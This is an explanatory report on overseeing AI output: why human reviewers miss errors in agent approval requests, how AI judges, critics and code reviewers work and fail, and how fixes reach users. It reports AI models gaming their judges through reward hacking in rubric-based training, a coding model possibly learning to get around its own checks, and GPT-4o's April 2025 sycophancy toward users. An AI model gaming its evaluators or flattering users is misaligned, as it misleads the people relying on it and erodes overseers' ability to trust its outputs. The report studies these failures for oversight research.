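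| Reviewers | Share of outputs that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | One command in a session | 14% |
| Radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 30% after the first ten | 20–46% |
| Volunteers (Hossain and colleagues) | 50% | 45–76% |
| Game players (Wauters) | 34% | 66% |
| Physicians, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 100% | 58% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show the effect of rarity alone. The physicians saw only errors and still did worse than the game players. But there are two reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors more often when they are rare.

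When dangerous requests are rare, suspicious reviewers refuse many safe requests for each dangerous one they catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewers who behaved like the best group in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues would have about a three in four chance of catching it, but they would also refuse about 142 safe requests. Reviewers could not work like that for long. They would start to approve more readily, and would then raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer dangerous requests. Many of Wauters's players also struggled to catch threats without blocking safe commands. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

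Reviewers also miss errors because they get little practice at spotting them. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 100 a day, they will see a dangerous one about every ten working weeks. They may not recognise it, and if they approve it and nothing visible happens, they will not learn from the mistake. The problem gets worse as models improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to learn from.

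### Loss of skill

The remaining cause is lack of practice, which takes effect over months or years. People who let a machine do a task may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge its work, and newcomers may never acquire it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because operators have to take over in the most difficult cases after losing the practice that would have prepared them.

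Loss of skill is the least well measured of the four causes. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of endoscopists as evidence that reliance on AI may erode diagnostic skill, but their own experiment was too short to test this. Other evidence is less direct. One often-cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would miss an error in someone else's essay. An employer could get better evidence by having staff do a sample of cases without AI every few months and comparing their scores over time.

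### The argument over keeping people in the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these causes into a general argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test in advance everything an AI agent might do, so someone has to supervise it as it works. Supervision takes attention, expertise and an understanding of what the agent is doing, all of which decline with extended use of automation. The design of current agents adds to the problem because they request frequent approvals and produce more material than a person can read.

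Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired users could make the model worse. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever has a confident summary, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries, which are then even easier to approve without thought. This is a plausible extension of how models learn to exploit a reward model's errors, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility they have not measured.

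They want to keep people in the loop, and they want developers and employers to treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions. They accept that better explanations and tools would help, but these still depend on the attention that long sessions use up. They also reject the idea that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers to ones that make them think.

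The argument is convincing about the strain on reviewers, but less convincing about the need for a person to do so many of the checks. Nobody can test an agent fully in advance, which is a reason to check its actions as they happen, but software did this far better than people in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks, as a supplement to human review.

Defenders of human review mostly accept that it often works badly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people will always have to oversee agents, because an agent can misread a goal, make a poor plan or carry out a good plan badly. But they also think a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent. They warn that a person without enough knowledge, visibility or control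 gets blamed for failures they could not have prevented. Duke Health's *Comment* lists similar conditions for clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a contrary proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. Such systems could then serve places with few clinicians.

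Human review has worked well in at least one setting. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers fixed nearly nine in ten of the faulty ones. Reviewers would have expected errors because they were so common. A clinician who was at the consultation can also check the note against their own memory, which a developer reading an unfamiliar command cannot do.

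Reviewers of such notes have more trouble catching omissions, because nothing on the page shows what is missing. They also spend much longer than someone clicking through permissions. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

Doctors' own reports are harder to interpret because doctors can't report the errors they overlook. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44 per cent of the 141 who used AI note-takers said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation. This shows that they were reading it, but not how many errors they missed. Edits to AI-drafted replies to patients are also an unreliable measure of how many errors doctors catch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, but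 a doctor who shortens a reply and softens its tone may still miss a wrong dose.

The dispute depends largely on whether an organisation can give reviewers the time and information they need at a cost it will accept. The case for human review is strong when a clinician has first-hand knowledge and several minutes to review, but weak when someone is approving their fiftieth command of the afternoon.

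### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most practical remedy for approval fatigue is to reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do limited damage, cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84 per cent. At that rate, a session with 60 requests would have about ten left. This saves work, and a correctly configured sandbox also limits the harm from a bad decision, but the figure does not measure whether people answer the remaining requests any better. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which assumes that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, suggests that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

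Narrower permissions can make the workarounds less dangerous. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool in which "Always Allow" applies only within a set boundary, such as one project folder. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts. They could stop the interruptions without giving the agent access to everything.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own judgement first. Usually the same reviewer may then change their answer, but the trial with heart sounds, published three months later, is evidence against allowing this. In the later blocks, the physicians' first answers were more accurate than their final ones. A hospital could instead send disagreements between the doctor and the AI to a second doctor. This would take more staff time, and it still needs a trial.

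Anthropic's experiment measured the catch rate by planting one error per person. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that executives who rely on human oversight should run such tests and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance assessments.

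Neither Neely nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial that shows whether planted errors make reviewers more attentive. Planted errors might help by making errors less rare, but reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted ones, which would raise the measured catch rate without raising the catch rate for real errors.

Measuring one person's catch rate takes a lot of data. To show reliably that it falls from 17 to 5 per cent during a session, an employer would need roughly 100 planted errors early in sessions and another 100 late. At one planted error per 100 requests, that reviewer would have to handle about 20,000 requests. Most organisations would have to pool the results for a whole team, which would also reduce the temptation to use them against individuals.

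Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation and enforced breaks, again without testing how they affect catch rates. Anthropic's figures for approval requests suggest that a fresh reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous commands and a tired one 5 per cent. At those rates, replacing every tired reviewer with a fresh one would still leave 83 per cent undetected. Rotation between assisted and unassisted work might do more to preserve skill, but that benefit would take months to appear.

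Fatigue-aware assignment, which would send the riskiest cases to the most alert reviewers, has the same upper limit. It also needs a risk score that can identify those cases. With a score that good, the system could hold the most dangerous commands automatically, or at least show the reviewer why a request looks suspicious. Fatigue-aware assignment makes more sense in work where fresh reviewers catch most errors and tired ones catch far fewer. If the rates were 90 and 60 per cent, moving 100 errors from tired reviewers to fresh ones would catch 30 more of them. A team could check whether its own gap is that large by planting errors at the beginning and end of shifts.

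## Feedback produced by AI

When reviewers miss most errors or have no time to look for them, software can do part of the judging. It can run a test, compare two answers, grade an answer against written criteria or point out possible errors to a person. Software doesn't get tired, but it repeats the same mistakes, and a model trained on its judgements can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Tests, labels, judges and critics

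A test with a definite answer is the most dependable kind of automated feedback. A program checks a model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known result, or runs the model's code and checks the output. A filter that checks drafts for the wrong amlodipine dose works the same way. Training on such verifiable results has been very effective in mathematics and coding, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). But a test covers only the faults somebody thought of. A dose check would pass a draft that gave the right dose but left out a dangerous drug interaction.

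No such test can settle whether a reply is clear or kind, so developers relied on people to compare answers, and later had AI models do some of the comparing. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI. The developers wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit these principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose from each pair of new answers the one that better fitted a principle. These choices were used to train a reward model, which guided the rest of the training as it does in RLHF. People still compared answers for helpfulness, while AI compared them for harmlessness. Using AI preference labels in this way became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

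An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) recommended such judges because they are fast and can explain their verdicts. It also found that most of them favoured whichever answer came first and that they tended to favour long answers.

A rubric, or set of written criteria, makes the grading more specific. For a reply about amlodipine, a hospital might give five points for the correct dose, three for saying when to call the clinic and two for plain language. The judge decides whether the draft meets each criterion, and the score is the share of points earned. A draft that meets every criterion except saying when to call would score 0.7. That score can serve as the reward in training.

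A critic model comments on possible errors and leaves the decision to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early critic for computer code. To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. Anyone rating a critique then knew at least one problem it should mention.

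CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those by contractors who worked alone.

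CriticGPT also found faults in training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor read its critique of one of these answers, they substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of how much critiques help people find errors, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse to begin with. A confident but mistaken critique could also have persuaded some contractors to give a lower rating.

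### What an AI judgement costs

AI is much cheaper than people for simple labels. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Even at $20 an hour, 4 cents pays for only about seven seconds of a person's time.

The difference is smaller when the judge has to investigate. In 2026, Anthropic's AI review of a code change costs $15 to $25 on average, the same as 7.5 to 12.5 minutes of a developer's time at $120 an hour. A developer who could review the change properly in five minutes would be cheaper. But a careful review that took 50 minutes, as the critiques by CriticGPT's contractors did, would cost $100, at least four times as much as the AI review.

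A cheap judge may also be less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models judge whether answers met their criteria, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run, agreed on 92 per cent of each. Whether the better judge is worth its price depends on how many labels an organisation needs and how it will use them. A mistaken label in a monthly report may do little harm, but thousands of them in training data can change the model trained on it.

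### When a finding is worth showing

OpenAI's current code reviewer is a successor to CriticGPT. It can run code and read a project's other files, which CriticGPT could not. In tests on GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for choosing which findings to show to developers. The reviewer should favour findings with a high value of

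P(correct) × saving − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a real bug now saves $90, checking a finding costs $10, and a false alarm does another $10 of damage, perhaps by making the developer less willing to read the next finding. A finding with a 50 per cent chance of being right is worth $45 − $10 − $5 = $30. At 20 per cent, it is worth $18 − $10 − $8 = $0. The reviewer should therefore show only findings with more than a 20 per cent chance of being right.

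This threshold depends on how serious the bug is. If fixing a bug would save $2,000, the finding is worth showing even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. If fixing a spelling mistake in a comment would save $5, the finding isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because reading it costs more than $5. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their reviewer will miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers will bypass a tool that wastes their time.

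By October 2025, the AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed their code in response to 46 per cent of these comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written changes. Within OpenAI's own engineering, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of comments.

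If authors acted on every correct comment and no others, all these figures would be well above the 20 per cent threshold in the example. But authors may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one to get the change approved. An average of 46 per cent can also include whole categories of comment that are rarely useful. None of the figures measures the catch rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers.

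### Why training needs a different reviewer

The same rule helps to explain why OpenAI uses separate reviewers for training and daily work. During training, nobody has to read each finding, and a false alarm doesn't annoy a developer. If verifying costs nothing and a false alarm costs $1, the threshold in the example falls from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, so a training reviewer can flag far more possible mistakes. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use often has to infer what the developer wanted.

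Trębacz and colleagues warn that a shared reviewer could fail at both jobs. A model trained too hard to satisfy that reviewer might learn to write overcautious or stylised code, which would make later review harder.

The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so the team watches for signs that it has learned to get around its own checks. So far, the reviewer has been about as useful on Codex's code as on people's. But when the team reduced the computing budget for reviews, the share of known bugs that the reviewer found fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal bugs that both people and the model overlook.

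### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic launched a more expensive reviewer in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes. According to Anthropic's October documentation, the tool is still a research preview with the same average price and duration.

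The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 per cent before it introduced the tool to 54 per cent afterwards, an increase of 38 changes in every 100. At $15 to $25 a review, each additional change with substantive comments costs about $40 to $66, or 20 to 33 minutes of a developer's time at $120 an hour. This is good value if the comments often prevent failures in live software, but the figures do not measure how often they do. If a team has the tool review every revision, a change with five revisions would cost $75 to $125 at the average price.

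The tool found problems in 84 per cent of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31 per cent of those under 50 lines. A team with a limited budget might therefore start with the large changes, although small ones can also be dangerous. The tool once flagged a one-line change that would have broken login for a live service, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect. The actual share could be higher, because an engineer can ignore a mistaken finding without marking it. Having experienced engineers judge a random sample of findings would be more informative.

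### When a clean review makes people careless

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on automated review a serious risk, because a team may treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee that the code is safe. Even an automated reviewer that works as intended can then make the whole process worse.

Suppose a developer who reads carefully catches 50 of every 100 bugs, and the team adds software that catches 40. If the developer still reads carefully and catches half of the remaining 60, the two together catch 70. But if the developer trusts the software and catches only a tenth of the remaining bugs, they catch 46, fewer than the 50 the developer caught alone.

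Anthropic's tool neither approves nor blocks a change by default, so a person still has to decide, whereas Meta's RADAR can accept some changes without a person. A team could measure over-reliance by planting harmless bugs that the AI reviewer is known to miss, then comparing how often developers catch them with and without an attached review that reports no problems.

### How a few human labels correct many AI labels

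AI judges make systematic mistakes, so more AI labels do not necessarily give a more accurate result. Suppose an AI judge passes 92 per cent of 10,000 outputs. The usual margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way, but this accounts only for chance. If the judge is too lenient, the true pass rate could be below that range.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how a small human-labelled sample can correct it. People label a random sample of the outputs without seeing the AI's verdicts. The difference between the AI's and people's pass rates on that sample is an estimate of the AI's bias, which the method subtracts from the AI's overall pass rate:

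corrected rate = AI pass rate on all outputs − (AI pass rate on sample − human pass rate on sample)

Suppose people label 200 of the outputs. They fail 10 that the AI passed, or 5 per cent of the sample, and agree with the AI on the rest. Subtracting 5 points from the AI's pass rate of 92 per cent gives a corrected rate of 87 per cent.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the disagreements vary. With n human labels and N AI labels, the 95 per cent margin is

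1.96 × √(variance of disagreements / n + variance of AI labels / N)

Here the variances are 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.92 × 0.08, which gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give 4.7 points. To reach 3.1 points without AI, people would have to label about 460 outputs.

The 260 human labels saved would have cost $1,560 at $6 each, while the 10,000 AI labels would cost $400 at 4 cents each. The method would make no financial sense if each AI review cost $15, because the 10,000 labels would then cost $150,000. Most of the benefit comes early. With 1,000 AI labels, the result is already as precise as one from about 360 human labels, and no number of AI labels could make it more precise than one from about 476.

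*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction from 460 to 200 labels is slightly more than half, but here the judge is right 95 per cent of the time and the model only 87 per cent.

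The original method can do worse than human labels alone if the judge is inaccurate. If the judge wrongly passed 10 per cent of outputs and wrongly failed another 10 per cent, its mistakes would cancel out on average, but they would add so much noise that an estimate from 200 human labels and 10,000 AI labels would be only about as precise as one from 110 human labels. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the AI labels less weight when they are less informative.

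Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these corrections on people's choices between answers from two chatbots, using three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 comparisons each. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, labelled all the comparisons, and the corrections used human labels for a random 10 per cent. Over 1,000 repeats of the random split, the uncorrected 90 per cent range never contained the true result in the worst cases. The ranges from the better corrections contained it about 90 per cent of the time, as they should.

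However, the corrected ranges were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Using only the 41 to 49 human labels, a simple calculation would give a range of about 24 to 26 points, so these judges added little or no precision. On one pair of chatbots, both judges were only slightly better than guessing, and although correction removes bias, it cannot make such poor judgments informative.

An organisation also needs a new human sample when it changes the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows that scores can change even when the answers stay the same. When larger Qwen3 models replaced smaller ones as the judge, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust improvement. Stronger judges were less influenced by the order and length of answers, but some bias remained.

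The method can also handle more complicated measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score covers the whole list of results for a query.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

The corrected rate shows that about 500 of the 9,200 outputs the AI passed are faulty, but not which ones. Escalating the cases in which the judge's confidence is low can find some of them. Kohli describes a framework, Trust or Escalate, that does this with a mathematical guarantee on how often the judge's remaining verdicts agree with people.

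Another method is to look for conflicts between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied comparisons in which people had scored two AI systems on four criteria and also chosen an overall winner. A rule that weighted the criteria equally produced 26,710 verdicts, 487 of which contradicted the person's overall choice. The researchers then selected the 2,222 verdicts (8.3 per cent) in which the winner's lead could disappear if the weights changed within set limits. These included 263 of the 487 contradictions (54 per cent).

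About one in eight verdicts in this queue was wrong, compared with fewer than one in 100 outside it. A person reviewing the queue would therefore find many more errors in the same time, but 224 errors would still get through. The criterion scores also came from people. An AI judge that scored the criteria wrongly could put the wrong answer clearly ahead, and that case would never enter the queue.

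### Judges with the same blind spots

An organisation might instead use several AI judges and send a case to a person when the judges disagree. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

On the main set of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of the judges was right 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge. It would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the judges' mistakes had been independent. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel, but identifying that judge also takes human labels.

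A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in their mistakes into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth about 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the three most similar pairs each paired judges from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

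Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of these. Having people answer the other 681 questions would have caught about 251 of the 280 errors.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But the overlap remained large on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and on a separate test in which judges chose the better of two answers. A human reviewer may add more to such a panel than a tenth model would, particularly if they have information that the models lack. Kohli did not test a panel that included both people and models, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

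### Models that learn to please the judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when a model is trained on the judge's scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training raises this total, so if exploiting a bias is easier than writing a better answer, the score can rise while quality stays the same or falls, which is called reward hacking.

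Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if three much stronger models all rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
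|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The percentages apply only to newly credited criteria, so they do not mean that most of the model's total score was undeserved. The rise under the weaker judge is still strong evidence that the model was learning to exploit that judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's score kept rising during this decline and so did not reveal it.

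Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. For example, if a reply about amlodipine had to give the dose and say what to do about swollen ankles, a judge might accept one that gave only the dose. They also gave credit for points an answer implied but did not state, or for a general discussion of the right topic.

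A better judge cannot make up for bad criteria. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria, but the original model's answers when they did not. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Developers can detect some exploitation of AI judges during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. A constant difference between their scores may only mean that one judge is more generous. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so people should also check a random sample of the answers.

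### Criteria that leave the choice open

Even when a judge applies every criterion correctly, the winner can depend on how the criteria are weighted, and the criteria alone do not determine the weights. Pan and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. One offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other gives a single short recommendation. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria for options and cost carry 70 per cent of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the criteria for brevity and a clear choice do.

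Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of answers with conflicts like this, each in both orders. The model chose a winner in 176 of the 400 trials. In 119 of those 176, or 29.8 per cent of all trials, it did not state the trade-off its choice depended on. A developer who trained a new model on these verdicts would teach it values that nobody had chosen or written down.

Clear instructions solved this problem. When told to choose a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, the model made no choice in any of the 400 trials. But on real answers that four people had scored identically, it still declared a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials where those scores favored different answers on different criteria. It followed the rule each time but had scored the answers differently from the people.

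People's values differ as well. Another analysis applied the same rule to each person's own scores and compared the result with that person's overall choice. The two differed in 0.6 per cent of cases, but in 28.8 per cent when the rule was applied to the average scores of three other people instead. An organisation therefore has to decide whose judgement it wants an AI judge to reproduce. A hospital could have its clinicians agree that a correct dose always outweighs a friendly tone, and send any conflicts this doesn't settle to a clinician.

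### Errors that users notice and judges miss

A patient who receives the wrong amlodipine dose may write back, "My doctor cut it to 5 mg." Neither the model nor an AI judge that saw only the draft and the medication list had that information.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much user feedback helps models improve faulty answers. The study used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had responded to a faulty answer. Two models tried to improve each answer, once with the user's feedback and once without. With feedback, the share of problems fixed rose from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

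The researchers then selected the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions without seeing the feedback. It preferred the fixed version in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. In the rest, it preferred the faulty version or called a tie.

These figures are uncertain because an AI judge also decided whether each problem had been fixed. On the real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with human annotators (a score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A second experiment provides firmer evidence. The researchers inserted known errors into good answers, such as a reversed condition in a program, and agreement with the annotators rose to 0.81. The AI judge preferred the fixed answer in 81 per cent of cases for the smaller model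 but only 55 per cent for the larger one.

This is probably because models have trouble recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's answers, it chose the fixed one 88 per cent of the time on questions where it had been able to correct the error without help, and 72 per cent of the time where it had needed feedback. The models also made more changes of style without feedback, which the judge seems to have favoured.

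A company that relied on such a judge could conclude that user feedback had made its model worse when the feedback had removed errors. It would be safer to ask the judge whether the new answer resolves the user's specific complaint, and to have people check a random sample of its verdicts. In the experiment with inserted errors, a bare statement that an answer was wrong raised the smaller model's success rate from 49 to 60 per cent, and an explanation of how to fix the error raised it to 81 per cent.

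## How fast a correction reaches users

A clinic can correct one wrong amlodipine dose within minutes. Changing the assistant so that it stops making the error can take hours to months, depending on the kind of fix, plus any time in a review queue.

| Fix | Typical time | What it changes | What it can break | Where a human check adds time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one output | Seconds to minutes | One answer | That answer | Reading the draft |
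| Change the instructions | Hours to days | Every answer that uses the prompt | Length, tone or accuracy of other answers | Reading test answers |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Every output that matches a rule | Acceptable outputs, by blocking them | Labelling examples and handling blocked outputs |
| Return to an earlier model | About a day | Every answer | The newer model's improvements | Deciding to do it |
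| Edit stored facts | Minutes to compute, days to test | Answers that depend on those facts | Related answers and general abilities | Checking reworded and related questions |
| Fine-tune | Days to weeks | One kind of behaviour, across all users | Abilities that the examples don't cover | Preparing examples and comparing versions |
| Full preference training | Weeks to months | Behaviour in general | Almost any behaviour | Comparing answers, testing and approving the release |

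The times for filters, edits to stored facts and ordinary fine-tuning are rough estimates. Testing a change often takes much longer than making it. Someone can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but Snider's hospital took from July to September to refine and approve its prompts.

Returning to an earlier model is fast because the organisation has already tested and used it, but this only helps if that model doesn't make the same error. It would not fix the amlodipine error, because the earlier model would not have the visit note either.

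An organisation can also use a fast fix to limit the harm while it prepares a slower one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives a fuller explanation and most of the dates below.

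| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
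| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began returning users to the previous model, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old model back, and paid users were still waiting |

The last entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Altman wrote that the rollback had started "last night", so it probably began on Monday evening.

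OpenAI gave more weight to offline evaluations and an A/B test than to its testers' doubts. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In the A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the company hadn't told its testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

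The sycophancy probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, an A/B test based on their reactions could easily favour sycophancy too.

### Slow detection and slow repair

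By a rough estimate, most of the delay came before OpenAI's first fix, the new instructions. OpenAI's accounts do not give exact times, so the estimate assumes that the release ran steadily from noon on Thursday to noon on Friday, the new instructions took effect at 11 p.m. on Sunday, and the rollback ran steadily for 24 hours from 8 p.m. on Monday. On these assumptions, total exposure was equivalent to every user having the faulty update for 104 hours, about 71 of them before the new instructions took effect. If the instructions halved the harm from then on, about 80 per cent of all the harm occurred before that point.

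Under these assumptions, an instant rollback on Monday evening would have prevented the equivalent of 12 hours of full exposure. Noticing the problem a day earlier would have prevented 24 hours. Acting on the testers' doubts could have prevented all of it. But OpenAI does not say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, so it is unclear how much always waiting to resolve such doubts would delay good updates. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems with behaviour even if the evidence is subjective and the A/B tests look good.

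Anthropic had more trouble detecting faults in Claude Code in 2026. On 16 April it added an instruction to make the agent's answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. The company had been investigating complaints since early March and had fixed a different fault on 10 April. Three faults affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced them.

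InfoQ (2026) explains why. Staff and customers were using different versions of the software, one bug appeared only in old sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect the effect of the new instruction. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had become more likely to start editing code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of her claims.

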